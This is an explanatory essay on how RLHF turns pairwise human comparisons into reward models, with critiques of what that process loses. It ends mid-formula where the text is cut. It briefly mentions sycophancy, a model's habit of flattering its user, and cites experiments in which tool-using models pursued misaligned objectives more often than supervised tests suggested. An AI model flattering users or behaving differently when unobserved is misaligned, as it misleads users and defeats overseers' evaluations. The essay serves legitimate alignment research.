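# What is lost when human judgement is reduced to pairwise comparisons of text

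## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their output. These judgements are usually pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a human rater preferred. RLHF suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for success but most people can pick the better of two attempts. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and developers still use it.

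Critics hold that pairwise comparisons cannot capture what human judgement rests on, namely a body, a personal history and having to live with the outcome. A narrower complaint is that a ranking discards information that a fuller report, such as a score or a written reason, would keep. Either complaint could be right without the other. Asking raters for more detail addresses the narrower complaint but may do nothing about the broader one.

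### One question, two answers, one click

Suppose a 70-year-old man writes to an AI assistant. His doctor doubled the dose of his blood pressure tablets last week, he now feels dizzy when he stands up, and he wants to know whether he can skip tomorrow's dose. The developer has a model produce two answers. One tells him to call his doctor or pharmacist today, to keep taking the tablets until he has spoken to them, and to call an ambulance if he faints. The other is longer and has neat headings. It explains why these medicines cause dizziness, adds that the dizziness usually passes, and leaves tomorrow's dose up to him. A contractor reads both answers and clicks the first.

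*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used clicks of this kind to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors also ranked the model's outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce responses with high numbers, subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. Each episode in this last stage consists of one prompt, one response and one number, so it doesn't include what the man did the next morning. A later shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on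 the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Four steps of reduction

Between the man's kitchen and the number, his case passes through four reductions:

1. A lived situation becomes text on a screen.
2. The reading becomes a judgement without stakes.
3. The judgement becomes a recorded choice.
4. Many choices become one fitted score.

The man's message leaves out how bad the dizziness is, whether he lives alone, and whether he fell last winter. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts, so a rater could misread what a user meant. OpenAI asked raters to infer the intent as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which presumably removed some of the harder cases. Harm was the hardest thing to judge. Raters at first marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped that label because it required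 too much speculation about how people would use the output, and instead asked narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content.

The contractor will not be taking the tablets, and nobody will tell her whether the man fell, but her job is at stake. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept raters who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and dismissed the weakest performers. A rater in that position has some reason to predict the researchers' verdict instead of reaching her own. Her detachment can also be useful, since the man with the tablets may well like the answer that lets him skip one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert mentions the open question of whether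 the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user. He traces the question to John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

A rater may have reasons for her choice, doubts about it and a degree of confidence in it. Developers have often collected this information and then left it out of training. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down how they understood each summary before seeing the original post and mark their confidence on a nine-point scale, and gave them room to explain themselves. The training loss used only which summary won, though the researchers did use the confidence marks to choose a cleaner validation set. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper that set the pattern for this work, Christiano, Leike and colleagues let raters declare two items incomparable and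 then dropped those pairs. Developers can reverse such choices, but they can't recover what was lost before the rater began to read.

Fitting a single score then pools choices made by different people about different prompts. Most pairs in the summarisation project had only one rater, so the data seldom show whether another would have disagreed. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert lists what the score has to compress: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats a reward model as a target for optimisation, not an accurate representation of human values. Yet pooling did less harm in InstructGPT than one might expect. OpenAI split its raters into five groups and fitted reward models to four. The models predicted the remaining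 group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were fitted to. However, all the raters had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the score would suit anyone else.

### The formula that links clicks to scores

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired contests. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it in a few lines. Each item has a hidden strength p, and the chance that item A beats item B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by the strength of A, and only the difference between the scores is left:

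P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often one player will beat another from the difference in their ratings.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises the average of this quantity over all recorded comparisons, where x is the prompt:

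loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded clicks most probable. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

The two answers about the tablets could score 2 and 1, 102 and 101, or −7 and −8. In each case the gap is 1 and the predicted chance of preference is 73%, so the loss is the same. Because raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant added to the scores can also differ between prompts. The clicks would look the same whether both answers were excellent or both were dangerous. The level of the scores is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would determine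 it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0. This single shift for the whole model still leaves the level for each prompt undetermined.

A single click doesn't record how strong a preference is, but strength can be estimated from many clicks on similar pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a 73% majority implies a score gap of 1. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this, describing the process as encoding human preferences into a reward model and then decoding them into a language model. They prove that as uncertainty about score differences approaches zero, the language model's behaviour converges on the original human preferences. The proof assumes that these preferences form a single reward function, which raters report with Bradley-Terry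 noise, so it doesn't address anything lost before a rater clicks.

Even at the click, the gap measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, which need not be how much hangs on the choice. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, and only 55% notice that its rival gets a dose wrong. The formula turns the spelling into a gap of 4.6 and the dose into a gap of 0.2. (What rankings leave undetermined in general is a matter for mathematical proof, taken up later.)

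### How little one label can carry

Raters often disagree, and the rate of disagreement puts a rough figure on the information in a label. Take the simplest possible picture. One answer in each pair really is better by some standard the raters share, and before anyone looks, either is equally likely to be that one. Every rater picks it with the same probability p on every pair, whichever side of the screen it is on, and raters err independently of each other. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

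a = p² + (1 − p)²

Raters in Ouyang and colleagues' project agreed 72.6% of the time, and raters of the summaries agreed 72 to 73% of the time. Setting the agreement rate a to 0.73 gives a probability p of about 0.84 that a label is right. A perfectly reliable label would carry one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A label that is right 84% of the time carries about 0.36 bits, which is one bit minus the remaining uncertainty, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), or 0.64 bits.

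The amount of information a comparison yields depends on the task. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student raters agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. By the same arithmetic, each comparison yields 0.31 bits for helpfulness and 0.61 bits for harmlessness.

The assumption that raters err independently roughly fits the evidence. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% or so that independent errors would predict. The assumption that all comparisons are equally difficult is false, since agreement in that project ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Allowing for uneven difficulty raises the estimate somewhat. In the extreme case, where 46% of pairs are obvious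 and raters guess at random on the rest, agreement is still 73%, but a label carries 0.46 bits on average. The assumption of a shared standard is more worrying, because if every rater falls for the neat headings, they all agree, and the calculation counts their common mistake as accuracy. So p measures how closely a rater follows the standard that raters share, which reflects the man's welfare only as far as they can judge it from the page.

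Ranking several responses at once gives less information than the number of pairs suggests. OpenAI showed its InstructGPT raters between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Thirty-six independent comparisons could carry 36 bits, but nine items have only 362,880 possible orders, so even a flawless ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Because of this redundancy, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data when OpenAI shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate observations.

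By the same arithmetic, the 64,832 comparisons in the summarisation dataset hold about 23,000 bits, a little under three kilobytes. That is tiny compared with the text from which a language model learns English and pharmacology, but it doesn't need to be large, because the labels only have to steer a model that can already write both answers.

### Why developers chose comparisons

Researchers adopted comparisons because some behaviour is easy for people to recognise but hard to demonstrate or specify. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach such behaviour to simulated robots and to agents playing Atari games. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip by moving its joints, and a formula for a good backflip is hard to write. They trained the robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons between video clips a second or two long, which took less than an hour to collect.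 Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which made the method practical.

They preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people found comparisons much easier to make consistently. *Optimizing with comparisons*, an early essay on Arbital, explains why by introspection: a rater often has no absolute sense of how good an option is, and her rating depends on what the system can do and what the alternatives were.

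Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model to exact scores taken from the simulator, so that human inconsistency played no part. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact values were hard to fit. Discarding correct magnitudes can therefore help a learner, though on the Atari games neither method was consistently better.

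The claim that people compare things more consistently than they judge them singly is less secure for text. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data, had pairs of raters judge the same 119 examples in two ways. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a single output was acceptable, and scored 72% on which of two outputs was better. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the second measure allowed ties and gave half credit when only one rater declared a tie. Raters are also likely to agree on acceptability by chance when most outputs pass. Two raters who each accepted 80% of outputs at random would agree 68% of the time. Even with these caveats, the study does not support the claim.

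### Where comparisons remain in use

Language models are now trained on other signals as well as preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026, September edition) divides the later stages of training into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model imitates sample answers. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF and related methods, works mainly on style and on qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The book covers written rubrics, which list criteria for a particular prompt, under AI feedback, and a language model marks answers against them.

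Lambert says in his lectures that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. The question about the tablets falls into more than one category. No program can verify the advice, and a doctor could write a rubric for much of it, but whether the reply is clear and kind to a worried man of seventy is a matter of preference. According to Lambert, almost everyone still reduces each pair to a chosen and a rejected response for training and keeps any ratings separately.

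Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Some products also ask users to pick between two answers. In that case the man with the dizziness is the judge. He knows his own situation, but he still has to choose before he finds out how the advice turns out.

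### Discarded information and information that matters

All four steps discard information, as any summary does, but the loss matters to a decision only if having the information would sometimes change the choice. For example, the unknown constant in the scores doesn't matter when choosing an answer for this man, because it doesn't change which answer scores higher. But if the developer wants to use the score to pick out conversations that a nurse should review, the score's absolute level matters, and the comparisons don't provide it.

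Random labelling errors often do little harm. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and used them to train reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the original labels were right 84% of the time, the reversal cuts the information in each from 0.36 bits to about 0.05. The reward models still kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure is worse than it sounds, since a model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing at random, but most of the results were above 90%. Thousands of weak labels can together provide a useful signal because random errors tend to cancel out. The reversed labels did make the models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities towards 50%. The models mostly ranked the answers in the same order, but with smaller gaps between them. The experiment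 does not show that errors shared by raters are harmless, since these accumulate in the same way that correct labels do.

The best-known evidence that recorded choices and a fitted score can transmit what raters like comes from InstructGPT. Raters preferred its outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a version with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. This evidence is strong, but it cannot show what raters missed, because the evaluation, like the training, relied on contractors who read text and had no stake in the answer.

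Suppose two men send the same message about their medication. One has mild dizziness that will pass, while the other fainted yesterday and did not think to mention it. They need different answers, but the raters and the reward model see only the message, so collecting more labels cannot help the model distinguish the two men. If four in five people who send this message resemble the first man, the best single piece of advice will suit only those four in five, and finer rating scales or written reasons from the raters would not improve on that. However, raters might prefer a reply that first asks whether the man has fainted, and comparisons can then train the model to ask. The missing information is therefore permanently lost only if nobody thinks to ask for it or the man could not put the answer into words.

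## Philosophical arguments that words cannot carry what judgement rests on

Echo Liu (2026) argues in *The Philosophical Impossibility of Value Alignment* that everything human values rest on resembles the thing the man with the tablets could not put into words. Liu posted the paper as a preprint in March 2026, without peer review. It belongs to a series of fifteen papers on how language models change human thinking. Liu describes the series' method as structural and philosophical rather than an empirical study of causes, so the argument depends on its premises.

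### Liu's argument

Part of Liu's case concerns time. RLHF presupposes a stable object, "correct human values", that training can approach. Liu denies that any such object exists, because value judgements change, societies construct them, and nothing outside them can serve as a check on progress. (Liu adds that widely used models alter the very values that developers train them on, a claim that only observation of deployed assistants can test.)

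The rest of the case is the broader complaint about the body and its history. It can be set out in five steps:

1. People's judgements of value rest on bodily experience, time lived through, vulnerability and having to bear consequences.
2. Putting a judgement into language loses these things, and no further use of language restores them.
3. RLHF takes in human judgement only as rankings of language.
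4. What survives differs in kind from human values, so it is not even an approximation to them.
5. RLHF therefore aligns models with something other than human values.

Liu concludes that the usual remedies must fail, because more data, more raters, added images and sound, and continuous updating would all repeat the operation that causes the loss. Liu says developers should give up "aligning to human values" as their goal. In a revised abstract, Liu limits the claim to current RLHF and current language models. The argument would not apply to a future system that accumulated experience, could be harmed and bore irreversible consequences, but Liu thinks such a system would no longer be an aligned tool.

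The argument depends mainly on its fourth step, since the first three establish only that something is lost. Liu calls substituting a model's output for human meaning a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating a thing as if it belonged to a different logical type. But a thermometer reading also differs in kind from heat, and people still use it to decide whether to wear a coat. Liu's charge is fair against anyone who claims that a reward score is identical to what people value, but it does not show that the score is a bad guide to what they value.

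Liu also presents the argument as converging with other impossibility results, including a trilemma that Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues describe in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. They say no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, remain computationally tractable and hold up under attack or changed conditions. This trade-off between engineering goals would apply equally to beings without bodies who disagreed with one another, so it does not support the claim about language.

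### What people know but cannot tell

The second premise has a much older and more careful source in Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the fact that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. They may even have a completely wrong idea of how they do it and still be able to ride.

Polanyi explains this by how attention works. A person attends to a whole by relying on the particulars that contribute to it, and cannot rely on a particular while attending to it. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, misses the ball. People can say what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on, so part of any skill, which Polanyi calls tacit, stays untold.

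The particulars are often bodily. Someone learning to find his way with a stick first feels it jerking against his hand. With practice he stops noticing the jerks and feels the objects at the far end instead, although everything he learns about them still reaches him through his palm. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but Polanyi says this knowledge is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. One of his examples is percussion, in which a doctor taps the patient's body and judges by touch and sound together.

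Polanyi extends the account to words. A speaker attends through a word to the thing it means, and anyone who repeats "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will find the meaning dissolving. Definitions of words for outward things must in the end rely on pointing at examples, and the learner has to work out for himself what the examples are meant to show. Cognitive scientists discuss a related difficulty as the symbol grounding problem: if a dictionary explains every word by means of other words, nothing in it connects any of them to the world. A reader who has nearly blacked out on the stairs brings something to the phrase "dizzy when I stand up" that the phrase does not contain. A system trained only on text has no such memory to bring. (How much difference this makes is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it.)

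This only partly supports Liu's second premise. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that breaking a whole into parts can deepen a person's understanding once they put the parts back together. He insists only that such analysis is always incomplete. He also does not tie tacit knowledge to vulnerability or consequences. A taxonomist's ability to identify beetles is tacit and takes years of practice, yet the taxonomist loses little by misidentifying one.

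### A choice can express what a description cannot

People can often act on knowledge they cannot report. Polanyi describes experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate a shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked which they were. He makes a similar point about faces. A witness who cannot describe a man may still pick him out of an identity parade. British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness by choosing eyes, lips and chins, but the likeness served only as one clue among others.

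A pairwise comparison is more like the parade than the file, because the contractor only has to choose the reply with the right tone for a worried man of seventy, without explaining why it is right. Liu counts a ranking as a form of language, but only the options are in language. The ranking doesn't describe anything, so it can carry a judgement that the rater could not have written down. This also complicates the narrower complaint that a fuller report would keep more, since a written reason adds one kind of information but may not include what led the rater to choose that reply.

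The parade works only because the witness can see the man. Polanyi recalls that Klaus Fuchs, asked to identify a suspected accomplice named Gold, hesitated over photographs and recognised him only in a film of him walking about. Similarly, a nurse might tell from how the man with the tablets gets out of his chair that he is likely to fall. She cannot use that skill on a typed message, so the contractor's click would not reflect it even if she were a nurse. Liu's claim that other media cannot help is too strong, because the film helped Fuchs and a video of the man standing up would help the nurse. But video would not give the contractor a stake in the outcome, since she is not the one who gets hurt if the man falls.

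Clicks are also hard to interpret. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that the same recorded choice may express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to steer the model. The contractor may have sensed danger in the second answer about the tablets, or she may just like short replies. A developer could find out which by showing her a short, dangerous answer and a long, safe one. Other ambiguities are harder to resolve this way, because a rater who conforms will do so on every pair.

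### How much loss a decision can bear

Even where the loss is permanent, it may be small. Write s for the man's full situation, t for the text of his message, a for a piece of advice, and u(a, s) for how well that advice turns out. The cost of seeing only the message is then

cost = E[ max_a u(a, s) ] − E[ max_a E[ u(a, s) | t ] ]

The left-hand term is the average result for an adviser who knows everything and picks the best advice each time. The right-hand term is the average result for an adviser who picks the best advice based only on the message.

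Suppose, as before, that four in five of the men who send this message have harmless dizziness and one in five has a serious problem. "Phone your pharmacist today" scores 9 out of 10 either way. "Carry on as normal" scores 10 if the dizziness is harmless and 0 if it is serious. The all-knowing adviser averages 9.8. The adviser who has only the message does best by always recommending the phone call, which averages 9, so the loss is 0.8. If the only alternative to carrying on were a trip to hospital, scoring 4 in harmless cases and 10 in serious ones, the loss would rise to 2. The size of the loss depends on whether some answer does tolerably well across all the situations that the text fails to distinguish.

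The example also shows where a rater's own experience could matter. Someone who has never seen an elderly relative break a hip might score the bad outcome 6 instead of 0. She would then prefer "carry on as normal" to the phone call, because its average would seem to be 9.2 when it is really 8. More facts about the man would not correct her, because her mistake is about how bad a fall is. A weaker and more plausible version of Liu's first premise is therefore that a rater who has not lived through certain things may misjudge how good or bad they are. It doesn't follow that only someone who has lived through them can judge correctly, since she might also learn how bad a fall is from a colleague, or from statistics on what happens to people after a hip fracture.

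*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats compression as helpful. It argues that if a very large number of separate values drove a person's behaviour, inferring them from that behaviour would take an unreasonable number of observations. Inference may become feasible if the brain first compresses those values into a few dimensions. On this view, inconsistency in people's choices is a symptom of the compression. However, the argument concerns compression inside the person before any choice is made, not between the choice and the reward model. Values that are easy to learn also need not be the ones the person would endorse on reflection.

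### Teaching values in words

If language lost everything that matters, people could not teach one another values by talking and writing. Much moral teaching does rely on more than words, since children have bodies of their own and live alongside the adults who teach them. It is harder for Liu to explain how adults learn values by reading about lives unlike their own. For example, someone who has never been poor might read a memoir about debt and become a more patient landlord. He would have learned some of what the author values without sharing her body or history.

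Liu's revised abstract takes up this objection through a dispute in Chinese philosophy. The Confucian philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) taught that people arrive at moral principle by patiently investigating things, including by studying texts. Some three centuries later, Wang Yangming held that people already have an innate moral knowing, *liangzhi*, and must realise it in action. Liu holds that RLHF has the same structure as Zhu Xi's path, because it tries to extract values from outside, and that Wang diagnosed the failure of that path five hundred years ago. This implies that human teaching succeeds because the words awaken something in the learner. Polanyi reaches a similar position without assuming an innate faculty. He says that a teacher depends on the pupil's intelligent effort to fill the gap that instructions leave, and that a pupil who fills it has discovered something the teacher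 could not tell him.

This is a reasonable account of human teaching, but it changes the argument. If the memoir can alter the landlord because of what he brings to it, then the words carried enough for him. Language is no longer the obstacle, and Liu needs the further premise that a language model brings nothing of the right sort. That premise can't come from the Chinese dispute, because Wang and Zhu Xi were both concerned with human learners. The dispute is also proof that extraction fails only if Wang was right and Zhu Xi was wrong, which philosophers still debate.

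Developers apply RLHF to a model that has already learnt to imitate an enormous quantity of human writing about pain, debt and regret. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that such models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, which would explain why they often use words of praise and blame appropriately. They add that these systems have trouble combining concepts and would be poor models of human beings on their own. Whether the systems grasp evaluative concepts well enough for comparisons to build on is an empirical question.

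One part of Liu's reply still holds. The landlord can try being patient, see how his tenants respond, and find out whether he understood the memoir. RLHF gives the model no such chance to test what it has learned. But this difference between human moral learning and RLHF comes from how developers set up the training, not from the nature of language.

### Are preferences the wrong thing to record?

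Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to RLHF for a different reason, which would apply even if words could express everything that judgement rests on. They object to what they call a preferentist approach, which treats people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, takes the maximisation of expected utility as the standard of rationality, and equates alignment with satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

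They mainly object that a preference is a thin concept. It ranks one option above another, and the ranking may reflect a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement that takes everything into account. Concepts such as health, honesty and humour are thick because they both describe and evaluate a thing. To judge a reply helpful, for instance, a person has to work out what the user is trying to do and whether the reply gets him closer to it. People construct their preferences out of many such judgements.

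Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. The contractor might first judge the two answers about the tablets separately for safety, clarity and respect for the man's independence, then weigh these judgements against each other where she can, and finally click. Only the click reaches the reward model. Another rater who cares far more about independence might choose the same answer because the other is so plainly dangerous, but disagree with her about a patient who wants to refuse surgery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that a system with data on people's preferences but not their reasons will extend those preferences to new cases in ways people would endorse.

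Sometimes people cannot weigh the values against each other at all. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may regard neither as better and yet not regard them as equal. If she were indifferent, a small bonus added to one option would make her prefer it, but when the values do not share a scale, the bonus may still leave her without a preference. Raters who are forced to choose produce a ranking even when they have none. If raters in this position split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two options the same score, just as it would if the raters considered them equal.

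Liu's point about accumulated time also has a precise counterpart here. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning values a course of events by adding up a reward for each moment, where s_t is the state of the world at time t and a_t is the action taken:

U = R(s_1, a_1) + R(s_2, a_2) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Such a sum cannot reflect the value of keeping a promise unless the description of the later state includes that the promise was made. A rater who reads a whole conversation can see a promise made at the start, but not one made last month. Unlike Liu's version of the loss, this one has an obvious remedy, which is to show the rater and the model the relevant history.

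Most of this critique falls under the narrower complaint. People can put many of their reasons into words, at least partly, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to language models as a way of learning what evaluative words mean. They want developers to align an assistant with norms for that role, which the people affected would negotiate. A supporter of Liu who adopts their conclusion must give up the claim that values are lost when they are put into language. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It criticises preferences for mixing values indiscriminately with other signals, but it also criticises values written as plain text, because unstructured text involves no commitment to any account of what values are. It proposes giving values an explicit structure, in "thick models of value".

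These critics describe how the field works. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports on an annotation of 94 papers on value alignment, most of which do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. This is good evidence about what researchers write, but it does not measure how using preferences in place of values affects a model.

Some preferences are also faulty before anyone records them. IEAI (2026), a brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes two long-standing objections to equating a person's welfare with getting what he prefers: he may be misinformed, or he may have adapted his wishes to constrained circumstances. For example, a man who has been dizzy for years may ask only how to sit down safely because he no longer expects a cure, and even a perfect record of his preference would reproduce that resignation.

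### Values that stop being updated

Spizzirri extends the argument against preferences to any fixed formal object that a developer optimises a system towards, including a written constitution. Such an object faces three old philosophical problems. Facts about what people chose cannot by themselves settle what they ought to choose, which is David Hume's gap between is and ought. Some values have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued. And a powerful system changes the world, so that its concepts no longer fit the cases it meets. In Spizzirri's example of this last problem, consent means at the time of training that the user explicitly agreed. Later, users who have grown attached to an assistant agree to things they would otherwise have refused, and the training data do not determine whether that counts as consent.

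Spizzirri argues that the usual workaround for each problem relies on something that another problem rules out. For example, a developer can respect plural values by keeping several scores instead of one, but the system still has to weigh those scores to act, and no record of behaviour determines how it should do so.

Little of this depends on bodies or personal histories. Hume's gap separates any description from any verdict about what ought to be done, so it would remain even if the training data included a complete record of somebody's life. A person reflecting on his own experience faces it too. People also have to act when their values conflict, and we don't usually say that they have abandoned their values by choosing. The argument about changing concepts is closer to Liu's concern with time, but raters also live in the changed world, and a developer can show them new cases and ask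 them new questions.

The April 2026 revision of *The Specification Trap* allows for this, holding that a specification becomes a trap only when it stops being revised in light of the process it governs. This contradicts Liu, who counts continuous updating among the remedies that must fail. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor, and leaves open whether anyone can build the alternative, a system that develops its values under social, embodied and consequential pressure. As evidence that the danger is already present, Spizzirri cites 2025 experiments in which models with tools and some autonomy pursued misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations had suggested. The experiments reveal a gap between tested and actual behaviour, but they do not show that the arguments from Hume, Berlin or changing concepts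 explain it.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether a loss does harm also depends on what the designers wanted from the raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. Under *evidence*, raters help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, a group of raters settles the matter because of who they are, somewhat as a legislature does, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

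Real projects assign raters different roles. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne reads this as treating the raters as a source of evidence. His example of authority is jury learning, a method that lets a developer decide which groups of people should determine a classifier's verdicts, and in what proportions.

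The statement from Ouyang and colleagues makes Liu's conclusion much less dramatic. A project that sets out to reproduce its researchers' preferences does not claim to capture human values in general. The rater's body and history are irrelevant to such a project, and when they lead her away from what the designers want, they become a source of error and the designers can overrule her.

When raters provide evidence about a fact, their experience matters to the extent that it makes them more accurate. Often it doesn't, and a majority verdict is usually enough. But Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their social position, to argue that often only people in a given position can foresee how a decision will harm them. A rater who has lived alone at seventy-five may notice that "call an ambulance if you faint" is poor advice for someone with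 nobody there to make the call. This version of the broader complaint can be tested, since a developer can recruit such raters and see whether they catch harms that others miss.

If the question is what a community thinks, we need to measure how its opinions divide. Suppose 60% of people find a reply patronising and 40% do not. Recording only the majority's answer loses this split, even if every rater reported her view perfectly.

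Some of the intuitions behind Liu's argument reverse when the question is what gives raters authority. A ballot paper doesn't record the voter's reasons, memories or strength of feeling, yet it still gives the losing side some reason to accept the result. According to Coyne, raters have authority because they are a random or representative group and the designers have agreed to let them decide. For authority, therefore, a record loses more by leaving out who the raters were than by leaving out why they chose. Having no stake in the outcome need not disqualify raters either, since courts keep people off a jury if they stand to gain or lose by the verdict.

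A single conversation can raise questions of all these kinds. The table applies Coyne's roles to the man with the tablets.

| Question put to raters | Role that fits | What the record most needs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound brisk or chatty? | Extension | Agreement with the designers' intention |
| Is the advice about tomorrow's dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | The judgements of people who know |
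| Would people of his age find the reply patronising? | Evidence about a community | The proportions on each side |
| Should the assistant help a competent adult who has decided to stop treatment? | Authority | Who took part and how they were chosen |

A request to pick the better answer combines these questions into one. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne thinks a rater with those instructions could not tell whether to apply company policy, her own standards or her community's. He recommends a separate process for each kind of question. He concedes this does not settle how to weigh the results against each other, though a single overall score already depends on a weighting that nobody has stated.

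Coyne's own example of evidence about a fact is whether a model has a medication dose right, and he treats raters as suitable judges because the designers know no better than they do. Even if so, that is a weak reason to rely on a contractor with no medical training when the developer could hire a pharmacist. The contractor's difficulty here is that she lacks a pharmacist's knowledge and never learns what happened to the patient, not that she lacks a body or a stake in his health.

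## Mathematical results on what rankings leave undetermined

Even if the developer hires a pharmacist who always picks the better answer, her clicks record only which answer is better, not by how much. Since 2025, several teams have proved that this omission alone can lead a developer to the wrong model, however many comparisons the developer collects. Some have also worked out how much extra information would fix the problem.

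### Comparing answers does not settle which model is best

Raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, but a developer has to choose a whole model. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) distinguish ordinal feedback, which records only which answer is better, from cardinal feedback, which also records by how much, on a scale comparable across prompts. They prove, as their main result, that no algorithm limited to ordinal feedback on answers can always find the model the developer would most prefer.

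The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Say the medical model gives a better answer to a man's question about his tablets, the verse model writes a better rhyme for a birthday card, and the two are identical on every other prompt. A developer who runs a health service wants the medical model, and another who sells greetings cards wants the verse model. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so their comparisons are the same. An algorithm that receives the same data must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the new ones will match too. The two developers stand for two things that a single developer might want, so the proof doesn't depend on disagreement among raters.

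The difficulty would disappear if some other model gave the better answer on both prompts. Developers can't always find such a model, partly because they limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27 of them, although the overall loss fell. This fits the idea that training makes some answers worse in order to make others better, though overfitting or mislabelled pairs could produce the same pattern.

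To see exactly what is missing, write r(x, y) for the value of answer y to prompt x. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of values, r₁ and r₂, lead to the same preferences among models exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

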